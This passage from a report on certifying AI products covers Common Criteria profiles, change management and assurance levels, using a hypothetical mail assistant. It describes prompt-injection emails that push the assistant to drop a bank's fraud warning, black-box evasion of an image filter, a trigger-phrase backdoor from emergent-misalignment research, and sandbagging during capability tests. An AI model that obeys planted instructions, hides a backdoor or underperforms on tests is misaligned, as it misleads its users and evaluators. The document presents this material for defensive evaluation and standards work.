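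| High | Object recognition in a self-driving car | White-box attacks that beat the same or a similar defence; it also adapts promising digital attacks to real camera angles and lighting |

This would save a lot of reading, but which shortcuts are valid depends on the product. Many vendors build on models whose parameters anyone, including an attacker, can download, so white-box attacks on those models belong at the basic level. A laboratory can ignore digital changes at the checkout only because the model there gets its images from a camera. A website that accepts image files has to withstand digital changes at every level.

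### Scoring one image attack

The Square attack is a published method for fooling an image classifier. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, from the European standards body ETSI, lists it among the techniques that need no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker takes a photograph, slightly changes the colours inside a randomly placed square, and submits the result. If the model's confidence in the right answer drops, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise, they discard it and try another square.

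Suppose a marketplace website screens uploaded photographs for weapons and shows the uploader a confidence score. A seller wants to list a gun. The ISO/IEC proposal doesn't give any points, so the points below are illustrative and apply the generic table's values to the new terms. In the last column, the site has stopped showing scores and blocks any account after 20 refusals. The Square attack no longer works, so the seller switches to the Boundary attack, which needs only the accept-or-reject decision but takes many more tries.

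| Factor | Site shows a score | Site shows only the decision and blocks accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day: 0 | A month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Outputs only: 0 | Outputs only: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | A few thousand uploads from one account: 1 | Many thousands of uploads from hundreds of accounts: 10 |
| Equipment | Laptop: 0 | Laptop: 0 |
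| Total | 4 (basic) | 17 (moderate) |

The first site would fail at any evaluation level. The second would withstand this attack at EAL4, which requires resistance only to enhanced-basic attackers. Both sites use the same classifier, so the improvement comes entirely from the ordinary code around it. That improvement could be lost if the site used a model that anyone can download, because the seller could work out the necessary change at home and upload one finished picture, for a total of about 3.

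Nobody yet knows whether two laboratories would give the same attack the same score. ISO/IEC's records listed ISO/IEC 25959 as a working draft on 25 February 2026 and still did in June. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), written for a talk on 1 October, eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States were still developing attack scenarios. The formal scope is image recognition, but the talk also covers threats to language models and agents. A later project may test the scores on a model product.

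### A draft requirement for Property 1

The ICCC talk *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026, speaker listed as Seth Nielson of Crimson Vista) describes two ways to certify a product that contains a large language model, and these happen to suit the mail assistant's two properties. The first works under the existing standard, at EAL2. The vendor treats the model as a component that enforces no security requirement, isolates it, and puts a deterministic "mediator" between it and anything it could damage.

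The gateway that checks outgoing mail against a list of approved addresses is such a mediator. A profile could cover it like this:

| Part of the profile | Draft for Property 1 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone who can influence the model, for instance by sending an email, makes the assistant send mailbox content to an address the user has not approved |
| SFRs | The gateway sends a message only if every recipient is on the approved list (FDP_IFC.1 and FDP_IFF.1). Only the user can change the list (FMT_MSA.1), which starts empty (FMT_MSA.3). The gateway logs every refusal with the address (FAU_GEN.1) |
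| Evaluation activity | The evaluator replaces the model with a test program. It requests messages to approved, unapproved and mixed recipients, uses the Cc and Bcc fields, submits malformed addresses, and tries to change the list. The evaluator also watches the network for other ways out |
| Pass mark | The gateway refuses every forbidden request and nothing leaves by another route; one failure fails the product |

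Every component here comes from the standard catalogue. Its dependencies also help the author, because FDP_IFF.1 depends on FMT_MSA.3, so the author must decide what the list contains until the user approves someone.

The test program lets the evaluator assume the worst about the model. The evaluator doesn't have to find an email that fools the assistant, because the program can request anything that a fully hijacked model could. Two laboratories would probably run much the same tests and get the same results. The most likely mistake is to overlook a route, so the profile should list the known routes and require a test of each.

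### A draft requirement for Property 2

Nielson's second route is a longer-term change to the standard. Communities would add packages of requirements to their profiles to set "guardrails for probabilistic outputs". According to the abstract, under the Common Criteria a given input should produce a predictable, repeatable output, which language models don't provide.

Randomness is probably the smaller part of that problem. A vendor can set a model to always choose the most likely next word, and it will then give nearly the same reply each time it reads the same email. But the evaluator still can't predict the model's reply to an email that nobody has tested it on.

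The profile also has to say what counts as obeying an instruction. A definition in the European draft helps here. CEN-CENELEC defines indirect prompt injection by its aim, which is to influence a system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". The profile's authors could therefore describe the assistant's intended use and test whether an attacker can divert it, without having to classify every sentence that might appear in an email. The numbers in this draft are illustrative:

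| Part of the profile | Draft for Property 2 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with enhanced-basic attack potential sends the user an email that makes the assistant act or report in a way the sender wants and the user did not ask for |
| SFR | An extended component: for each family of attacks in a named, numbered attack set, the attacker's goal succeeds in at most 1% of trials, with 95% confidence |
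| Evaluation activity | The evaluator fills a test mailbox, gives the assistant an ordinary task, adds a hostile email with a goal fixed in advance, and checks whether the assistant achieved that goal. The evaluator then spends a set time searching for attacks outside the set |
| Pass mark | At most 5 successes in 1,050 trials for each family, and no single email that succeeds 3 or more times in 20 repeats |

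Fixing the goal in advance gives the evaluator something close to a known right answer. For example, the mailbox might contain a fraud warning from the bank, and the hostile email might tell the assistant to leave that warning out of its summary. If the warning is missing, the attack has apparently worked. The evaluator should then run the same task without the hostile email to check whether the assistant omits the warning anyway, which would be an ordinary mistake.

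An evaluator can also make the opposite error and pass a product that should fail. Patel points out that most of an evaluator's work is provoking failures and watching the product refuse, and that it must refuse for the right reason. A router that rejects a broken certificate chain because of an unrelated error has not passed. Likewise, an assistant that crashes on a hostile email has not resisted it, so a trial should count as a success for the vendor only if the assistant resists the attack and completes the user's task.

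Some user instructions would have to stay outside the profile. If a user tells the assistant to "deal with whatever the suppliers need", the evaluator can't say in advance which of the suppliers' requests the assistant should follow. The evaluated configuration could exclude such instructions, or make the assistant ask for confirmation before acting on them.

### Choosing the pass mark

The simplest rule would be 300 trials per family with no successes, since 3/300 is 1%. But suppose that the set has ten families and that an assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, ten times better than required. Over 3,000 independent trials it would have

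$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05,$$

or a 5% chance of no failures at all. A very good product would nearly always fail the evaluation.

The laboratory can solve this by running 1,050 trials per family and allowing up to five successes in each. An assistant with a true rate of 1% in a family would have about a 5% chance of passing that family, so the rule gives buyers the same confidence as before. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would expect about one success per family and would pass all ten families about 99% of the time. This takes 10,500 trials instead of 3,000, which matters little because a laboratory can run many copies of the software. Checking the results takes more work. A program can read from a log whether the assistant sent a message, but a person may have to read the summaries.

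A rate can also hide one very effective email. An email that worked every time would add only one success to the 1,050 trials, but an attacker would send it to everybody. The draft therefore uses the repeat test from the biometric toolbox. The evaluator resends each email that succeeds, and the product fails if any of them works reliably.

The stated attack potential determines how far the laboratory has to search beyond the set. An expert (6 points) who buys a copy of the assistant, uses public information and a laptop, and works for two weeks (2 points) scores 8, which is basic. After a month (4 points), the total is 10, which is enhanced-basic. At the level in the draft, the assistant should therefore withstand an expert who adapts the attack for about a month. The laboratory would need either a search of similar length or a good argument for a shorter one. The week that the phone module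 allows for penetration testing would not be enough.

Somebody also has to maintain the attack set. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* sorts attacks into 12 types across four surfaces (training, model, input and output). This list could be a starting point, but a laboratory needs recipes as well as categories. Publishing the exact emails would be a mistake, because the vendor could train the assistant to recognise them. The community could instead publish the recipes and have each laboratory generate fresh emails from them.

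Part 4 of the Common Criteria calls for "objective, repeatable and reproducible" evaluation activities (ISO/IEC, 2026). Two laboratories could meet this requirement with different emails made from the same recipes, because they would be estimating the same rate, much as two polling firms do with different samples of voters. They would have to reproduce the procedure and get similar results, though borderline products might still pass in one laboratory and fail in the other.

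Standards for measuring such rates are still developing. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) noted that existing standards seemed to lack metrics for robustness. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 now covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

### Can a profile cover behaviour that nobody can list?

Patel's objection that a profile's precision "rests on enumerability" applies to any profile for a learned component. A learned function has no list to check, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them beforehand. Patel therefore thinks the evaluation resembles the vulnerability search, but without the limits that keep that search manageable.

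The objection applies to the draft for Property 2 but not to the draft for Property 1, because the latter makes no claim about the model. The Property 2 draft gives evaluators a list to work through, but the list contains only attacks that somebody has thought of. If an assistant resists all ten families, the evaluation shows only that it resists those ten and whatever else the evaluator had time to try.

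Patel's question of what a requirement should assert has a workable answer for at least one kind of classifier, the biometric recogniser. Nobody can list what a fingerprint recogniser will do with every finger, but its protection profile can still set a maximum error rate. Stating a rate is also more honest. Bezombes and colleagues observe that machine learning systems can't achieve perfect precision and perfect recall together, so they will sometimes raise false alarms or miss real cases.

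The reply is strongest for error rates on strangers, the part of biometrics that least resembles prompt injection. Those rates are meaningful because the people tested are a sample of people in general, and next year's strangers will have much the same kinds of fingers. Fake fingers have no such population to sample, and the biometric community can test only with the recipes it knows. Hostile emails are like fake fingers. The 1% in the draft is a rate over emails that a laboratory generated from known recipes, and it doesn't predict how often a new kind of attack will work, so a strong model might pass the test and its buyers would still have learned little about new attacks.

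For the mail assistant, a measured rate would still be useful, because it would let buyers compare products and would expose an assistant that falls for attacks already in circulation. The profile can also cover actions fairly thoroughly, because the assistant has a fixed set of tools. It can state an attacker's goal for sending, deleting, forwarding and editing the calendar. It can't cover summaries as thoroughly, because there is no fixed list of what the assistant might write.

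A general-purpose model sold on its own has no fixed set of tools or tasks. A profile for it could not specify what an attacker would want or what the user had asked for, so it could not distinguish a successful attack from normal use. Products built on the model would need separate profiles, and a good result for one would not carry over to another. If the mail assistant's model also ran a coding assistant, the hostile text would arrive in web pages and program comments, and the worst outcome might be a command that wipes the user's disk. The laboratory would therefore need a different attack set and would have to repeat its measurements.

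## How long does a certificate hold when the model changes?

A laboratory would also have to repeat its measurements whenever the vendor changed the model. Both schemes certify a fixed version of a product, so strictly speaking the next release has no certificate. Vendors of ordinary software have had this problem since the 1980s, and each scheme introduced a way to extend a certificate to a new version without a full evaluation.

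### Rating maintenance under the TCSEC

The NSA introduced the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP) in 1989 for products rated C2 or B1, and extended it to the higher classes in 1992. The vendor did most of the work. Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues (1995), in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document*, describe these steps:

1. During the original evaluation, the vendor writes a plan for managing later changes, and the NSA approves it.
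2. The vendor appoints security analysts from its own staff. The NSA trains them, and the vendor must give them the authority to approve or refuse changes.
3. For every change, the vendor records what it altered, which parts of the product and its documents are affected, and why the security functions still hold. The analysts review this record. They also consider changes together, since two harmless changes can conflict.
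4. The vendor reruns the security tests, and both the vendor and the NSA audit a sample of the records.
5. The analysts defend a report on the new version before a review board, and the NSA decides whether to extend the rating.

At B2 and above, NSA evaluators took part in the analysis. A board reviewed planned changes before the work began. The team repeated the penetration tests, the covert channel analysis and, at A1, the mapping from specification to code. A vendor that no longer wanted to maintain its formal specification could ask to drop from A1 to B3.

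RAMP relied on people who understood the product, so a company that bought a rated product from its original vendor had to go through an evaluation of its own before it could use RAMP. The NSA had no other way to judge how well the company knew the system. These products were operating systems with documented modules, but even vendors who knew them well generally had to run the whole test suite after a change because, as Bergendahl and colleagues explain, nobody could determine with confidence which tests the change had left unaffected.

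### Minor and major changes

The Common Criteria equivalent is called assurance continuity. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rules issued by the board that develops the criteria, the vendor lists every change and works through the evaluation evidence item by item. It checks whether the change affects the security target, the design, the manuals, the tests or the vulnerability analysis. The national authority then decides how to treat the new version:

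- If the change is **minor**, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate. A laboratory gets involved only if the vendor has changed its development environment. Vendors can usually do this for up to two years after certification.
- If the change is **major**, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing whatever results still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

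The Swedish certification body works from a 2024 revision of these rules and still offers both routes, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

A third procedure, re-assessment, is for products that have stayed the same while attacks have improved. The laboratory repeats only the vulnerability analysis and, where necessary, the checks on the development environment. According to IPA's *Assurance Continuity*, a certificate that passes in Japan is by default valid for five years from the date the laboratory completes the re-assessment, provided the vendor agreed in advance to publish the result. A mail assistant would need re-assessment even if nobody retrained its model, because people keep inventing new ways to fool language models.

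The CCDB has no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones. The size of a change is a poor guide, since a small edit can have far-reaching effects on assurance and a widespread one may have none. The authority has to judge whether the change undermines the evidence, so a vendor can change more without undermining the evidence if the evaluation examined less. At EAL1 the evaluators never see the source code, so the CCDB gives a change to the source code as an example of a minor change.

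### Patched or certified

Even a minor change takes time to process, and attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. When a vendor releases a security patch, customers can either install it and run an unevaluated version or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Patel describes fleets of certified devices split between the two versions.

The patch may introduce a new flaw, so the certified version is sometimes the safer choice. ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), a draft standard on this problem, leaves the decision to the customer's risk assessment and says that customers who stay with the certified version should put other protections in place. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the patch fixes, most customers should probably install it, since they would be trading a known danger for a possible one. But a customer whose contract requires a certified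 version may not be free to do so.

### Why retraining is harder

Suppose attackers discover that the mail assistant obeys instructions formatted as a calendar invitation. The vendor collects a few thousand such emails, trains the model a little further to ignore the instructions in them, and ships it. With ordinary software, the vendor would list the modules it had edited and trace what depends on them, but here it has no modules to list, and the new parameters may change how the model does any of its other tasks.

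Betley, Tan and colleagues showed how far such effects can reach in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance because they recommended something harmful. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

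Two variations on the experiment are particularly awkward for a certifier. In one, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user's request said it was for a security class, and the misalignment did not appear. A reviewer who compared only the code in the two data sets would have found no difference. In the other, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

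In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment at rates of up to 40% by training models on text such as bad medical advice. They also produced it by training one very small add-on to a single layer without changing any of the original parameters, so an impact analysis would have listed a single changed part.

Both studies deliberately used bad training data. A vendor's routine update would probably have much milder side effects, but the vendor would have to test the model again to show this, because the training data and a list of changed parameters are not enough.

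Under the CCDB's approach, retraining could even count as a minor change. If a light evaluation collected no evidence about the model's parameters, every design document stays correct when they change. The authority would have to object that the old tests and vulnerability analysis no longer apply.

How much retraining matters also depends on what the certificate covers. The mail gateway enforces Property 1 (mailbox content goes only to approved addresses), and its proof does not depend on the model. The CCDB treats a change to software outside the evaluated boundary as probably minor if the interface stays the same, so the vendor could replace the model every week and keep a certificate for Property 1. The laboratory measured how well the model satisfied Property 2 (the assistant never obeys instructions in an incoming message), so the measured rate applies only to the old parameters.

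When a vendor rents its model, the supplier may change it without the vendor's knowledge. To claim Property 2, the vendor would need a contract that fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give notice before retiring it.

### Evaluating the patch process in advance

One remedy is to evaluate how the vendor makes patches before it has to make any. ISO/IEC published a method for this in November 2023 as ISO/IEC TS 9569, *Patch Management Extension for the ISO/IEC 15408 series and ISO/IEC 18045*. In the draft, it works as follows:

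1. During the first evaluation, the laboratory examines the vendor's written rules for developing, testing and releasing patches, and looks for evidence that the staff follow them.
2. The laboratory evaluates the product's update mechanism, including whether anyone could bypass the check on a patch's authenticity, and installs a test patch.
3. For each later patch, the vendor writes a security relevance report that lists the flaws, the changes and their effect on security. It also updates the evaluation evidence.
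4. The national authority decides how much credit to give for this. It might offer a fast track to re-certification, or accept security patches by default and penalise vendors who break the rules.

The vendor's rules must provide for testing each patch before release, but the method does not require a laboratory to test the patched product. The method gives customers some reason to trust a patch before re-certification and gives the laboratory fresh evidence to start from. Certifiers are still learning how to use it. The 2026 agenda of the ICCC included a talk by a German certifier and a laboratory manager on their experience and "surprises" with the method.

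The vendor of the mail assistant could complete most of the report for its calendar invitation fix. It could name the flaw and describe the added training data, but it could offer only test results for the fix's effect on security.

### The 2025 changes to the European scheme

The EUCC, the EU's scheme based on the Common Criteria, adopted its own definitions of major and minor changes in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact" the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a minor change as one that does not. Its introduction lists removing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the most urgent patches should go back to a laboratory. Retraining would presumably count as major whenever the certificate covers the model's behaviour, since nobody can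 rule out an adverse effect without testing.

The amendment is also stricter about re-assessment than the CCDB's international rules. If an unchanged product fails against new attacks, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, and may issue another with a different scope. Under the CCDB's rules, a vendor that publishes the failure keeps its certificate, with a public note of the level of resistance the product still reaches.

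A certification body may now also certify a product series, a set of products one vendor has built on the same functional basis to meet the same security needs. The products may differ in hardware or software. A vendor that sells its assistant with a small, medium or large model might apply for this. Series certification would make sense for the gateway, which is the same in all three versions. For Property 2, the laboratory would have to measure each model separately, because a hostile email that fails against one may work against another. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* says that guidelines on product series and typical changes are now available, but the certification body decides each case.

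### Agreeing on changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further for medical devices with learned components. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
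- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. For example, a plan for software that marks possible fractures on X-rays might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided the software still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a sealed test set and raises no more false alarms than before.

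This suits a device with one task and a known right answer for every test image. The mail assistant's vendor could also list its planned updates and the attacks each one must resist, but it would have much more trouble listing the side effects to check for, because the assistant can write anything.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider documented beforehand. A side effect that nobody predicted would presumably fall outside the exemption, but only if the provider noticed it. An ordinary mail assistant probably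 wouldn't count as high-risk, so its vendor could ignore this rule.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. The modification has to use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This may be a practical way to divide legal duties, but it is a poor test of whether old evidence still holds, because fine-tuning on 6,000 examples can change a model's behaviour while using a minute fraction of that power.

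### Testing every release

All of these remedies need test results for the new version, and a vendor can produce many of these results automatically. It could run the whole Property 2 suite on each release, much as RAMP vendors reran their tests.

Frequent testing makes it easier to pass by luck. In the draft profile, an assistant that fails 1% of the time against one family of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing the tests for that family. Now suppose the vendor trains 14 slightly different candidates, all equally weak against this family, and releases whichever one passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

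$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

This can happen without any dishonesty by the vendor, because engineers naturally keep adjusting a model until it passes. A scheme could require vendors to report every attempt, or let them use a private suite for development while the laboratory runs its own test once on the final candidate.

A fixed suite also goes out of date, so the laboratory has to add new attacks. It should keep the old ones, because retraining against a new attack can bring back an old weakness. It should also compare releases email by email. Two versions could each fail five of 1,050 trials, but on entirely different emails. That would suggest the update had changed more than the vendor intended.

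### Certifying the developer instead

If products change too fast to certify, a scheme could certify the organisation that makes them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, manage its data, document its testing and carry out internal audits. Outside auditors check that it does. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

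A new model doesn't invalidate such a certificate, because the certificate covers the company's procedures. It is evidence that, within a stated scope, those procedures met the standard and the company was following them when the auditors visited. It includes no failure rate for any model and no finding that a particular model is secure. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable test results, so two certified companies could accept models that obey hostile emails at very different rates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate. It has released many models since, and a buyer can't learn from the certificate how any of them performs.

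RAMP also relied on the vendor's process, but only after evaluators had examined the product at length. The vendor then had to test each new version and defend it before a board. TS 9569 likewise starts from an evaluated product. ISO/IEC 42001 requires no product evaluation, so an organisation with orderly procedures and a weak model could still be certified.

Process evidence has one advantage for learned components. An auditor can't tell what a parameter is for, but can find out who can alter the training data, whether the company keeps its test sets out of training, and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release. These checks address real threats, such as an insider who poisons the data, and remain useful when the model changes. The company should also have records of which releases failed their tests and what it did about them, although the certificate gives buyers no right to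 see those records.

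## Should AI certificates come in ranked levels?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no grades, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between two certified companies. The TCSEC was designed to solve this problem with a single public scale, so that a procurement officer could ask for B2 or higher. Its chain of evidence doesn't work for a language model, but the scale could be revived without it. Several organisations have already proposed or adopted levels that apply to AI, though these levels rank very different things.

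### Four things called a level

People who talk about levels for AI may be ranking any of these:

- **Harm:** how bad the result could be if the system fails or somebody misuses it.
- **Capability:** how much the model can do.
- **Safeguards:** how strong the protections around it are.
- **Evidence:** how good the grounds are for believing a claim about the system.

For the mail assistant, potential harm, capability, safeguards and evidence can vary separately. Harm depends on the setting as well as the product, so the same assistant could do little harm at a florist's and a great deal at a defence ministry. A stronger model is more capable, which may make the assistant harder to fool but also more useful to anyone who does fool it. Adding the gateway strengthens the safeguards. If a laboratory then tests the gateway and finds nothing wrong, the evidence improves, although the assistant behaves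 as before.

Harm and capability determine how much protection a system needs, while safeguards and evidence describe the protection it has. A TCSEC class combined safeguards and evidence into one grade, so a buyer who saw only the grade couldn't tell whether a product had missed a higher class because it lacked a safeguard or because it lacked sufficient evidence.

### A ladder of evidence

The proposal closest to a new assurance scale comes from AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

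| Level | Duration | Access | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model with safety filters on or off; its visible reasoning; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; some attack testing; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
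| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents | Repeats of some company tests; extensive attack testing; a check that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their training data; internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware |
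| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; short-notice inspections | Several independent teams; physical dissection of hardware samples; rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new ways to cheat |

The levels differ mainly in how dishonest the auditor assumes the company might be. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word. At AAL-4, they assume that it has ample resources and is trying to deceive them, an assumption that would suit an arms control treaty. Common Criteria evaluators grade the attacker in a similar way, but that attacker is an outsider rather than the company itself.

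The AAL indicates how much confidence to place in an audit's findings, not how well the company performed, so an AAL-3 audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor. The scope also widens from one system at AAL-1 to everything the company does at AAL-3, so audits at different levels may assess different things.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all of the most capable AI systems and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

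### Ladders of safeguards and harm

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), introduced in 2023, on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The levels originally described models, but since Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, they have described sets of safeguards. Separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs a stronger set. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold, so "ASL-3" was not a measurement of the model. Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, relies less on fixed levels and more on a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

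In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for protecting a model's weights (its parameters) from theft. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels rank only protection against theft, so a company could reach SL5 and still sell an email assistant that follows instructions in any email it reads.

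The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three assurance levels, basic, substantial and high, and the choice among them must take into account the risk of the product's intended use. At the basic level, evaluation can consist of a document review. The substantial level, which is aimed at attackers of limited skill, adds a check for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests of the security functions. At the high level, evaluators also run penetration tests to see whether the product withstands skilled attackers with significant resources.

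Aviation engineers work out what would happen if a function failed and assign a design assurance level accordingly, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). For software, DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Levels A and B differ by more than two objectives, because at A someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of the objectives, compared with 18 at B.

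Some of that evidence means little for a neural network. At level C, for example, the tests must run every statement in the code. But a network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, so a handful of tests could meet this objective and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for learned components. Its drafts add objectives for the training data, the training process and the match between the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. They cover only models trained on labelled examples before installation and then frozen, so they would exclude a chatbot also trained by having developers score its answers.

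The 2021 Austrian proposal also ranked harm, with four criticality levels for a system's impact on people, the environment and organisations. Winter and colleagues could write an audit catalogue only for low-risk uses of supervised learning (training on labelled examples), where people can define the problem precisely. The levels for more critical systems therefore had no audit.

| Ladder | Harm | Capability | Safeguards | Evidence |
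|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCSEC classes | Guides the choice of class | | Ranked | Ranked |
| AI Assurance Levels | | | | Ranked |
| Anthropic's ASLs | | Decides the level | Ranked | |
| RAND's security levels | | | Ranked | |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | Guides the choice of level | | Stronger attackers at higher levels | Ranked |
| TÜV Austria's criticality levels | Ranked | | | |
| Aviation's assurance levels | Decides the level | | | Ranked |

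A product could therefore be "level 3" on several of these scales at once, and the number would mean something different each time.

### What a public scale is good for

Roger Schell wanted ranked classes because procurement officers couldn't judge technical designs. A hospital buying a mail assistant today has the same difficulty. The draft profile for Property 2 (the assistant never obeys instructions in an incoming message) would give the hospital a failure rate for each of ten families of attack, and few hospitals employ anyone who could judge whether those rates are good enough. With ranked levels, the hospital could write "at least level 2" into its contract.

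Regulators could set a minimum level in the same way, without putting the details of each test into law. They could raise it later or require a higher level for riskier uses. Developers get a target and a rough price for reaching it. By AVERI's figures, a small company might be able to afford AAL-1 but not the next level.

People disagree about whether a scale should include levels that nobody can reach yet. The TCSEC dropped class A2 to avoid including such a level. Brundage and colleagues define AAL-3 and AAL-4 partly to show researchers what to work on. That seems reasonable for a research agenda, but a government that wrote AAL-4 into law today would require audits that nobody can perform.

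### Comparability or depth

Patel describes a trade-off between the two styles of Common Criteria evaluation. Exact conformance makes products in one category comparable but doesn't grade the depth of evaluation. EALs do, but products with the same EAL may have been evaluated against quite different claims.

The goals of comparable results and deep testing conflict partly because of how evaluators work. Results are comparable when every laboratory follows the same steps, but those steps can include only attacks that somebody has already thought of. To go deeper, a laboratory has to let skilled people follow their own ideas, which will differ from one laboratory to another.

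A scheme can still partly combine profiles with ranked levels. Smart card profiles already fix the claims and require an EAL. A profile for the mail assistant could fix its two properties and grade only the search for new attacks. On the attack potential scale, two weeks of searching by an expert would rate as basic, a month as enhanced-basic and four months as moderate. Buyers would then know that a higher grade meant a longer search for failures of the same claims.

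The higher grades would be hard to use, though, because a vendor might replace its model twice during a four-month search, leaving the laboratory with a thorough report on a version no longer in use. A deeper evaluation is more practical for Property 1, the gateway's claim about approved addresses, because the vendor rarely has to change the gateway.

### Where ranked levels go wrong

Anyone who writes a scale has to decide in advance which improvements count as moving up. The TCSEC put secrecy ahead of the accuracy of business records, but it was based on settled rules for classified documents. People who design a scale for AI have to guess which abilities and failures will matter in three years, and a bad guess becomes difficult to correct once contracts and laws refer to the levels.

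Vendors also tend to stop at the level their customers require, as most did at C2 or B1 under the TCSEC. Capability thresholds give developers little reason to look hard for a model's best performance, because a score just below a threshold lets them avoid paying for stronger safeguards. A model may also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors would start to investigate this at AAL-2, so a capability score from a lighter audit deserves less trust.

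A single grade can also hide uneven evidence. Patel gives an example from testing network devices. When the device acts as a server, the evaluator connects to it from a laptop that has all the test tools. When it acts as a client, it has to start the connection itself, and the evaluator sometimes has to copy the tools onto the device. Functions that are harder to test get tested less, and the certificate doesn't record this. The mail assistant would have the same problem, because its summaries are harder to check than its actions.

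One remedy is to grade each claim separately, for example with strong evidence for Property 1 and limited evidence for Property 2. But this soon makes products hard to rank. Suppose two products have random, unrelated grades from 1 to 4 on each of four claims. One of them matches or beats the other on all four only about 30% of the time. Real grades would be correlated, so more pairs could be ranked, but buyers would still often have to decide which claim they care about most. Patel also questions whether procurement officers would read the extra detail.

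### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether a single measurement could define ranked levels. The debate concerned limits on AI development, but certifiers would face the same difficulties. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure in safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its principle that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. In the terms used above, capability would set the level, and safeguards would be required to move up.

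Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is calculated from the same error, $-\ln p$, that the first stage of training reduces. For a text of $N$ word fragments,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Lower is better.

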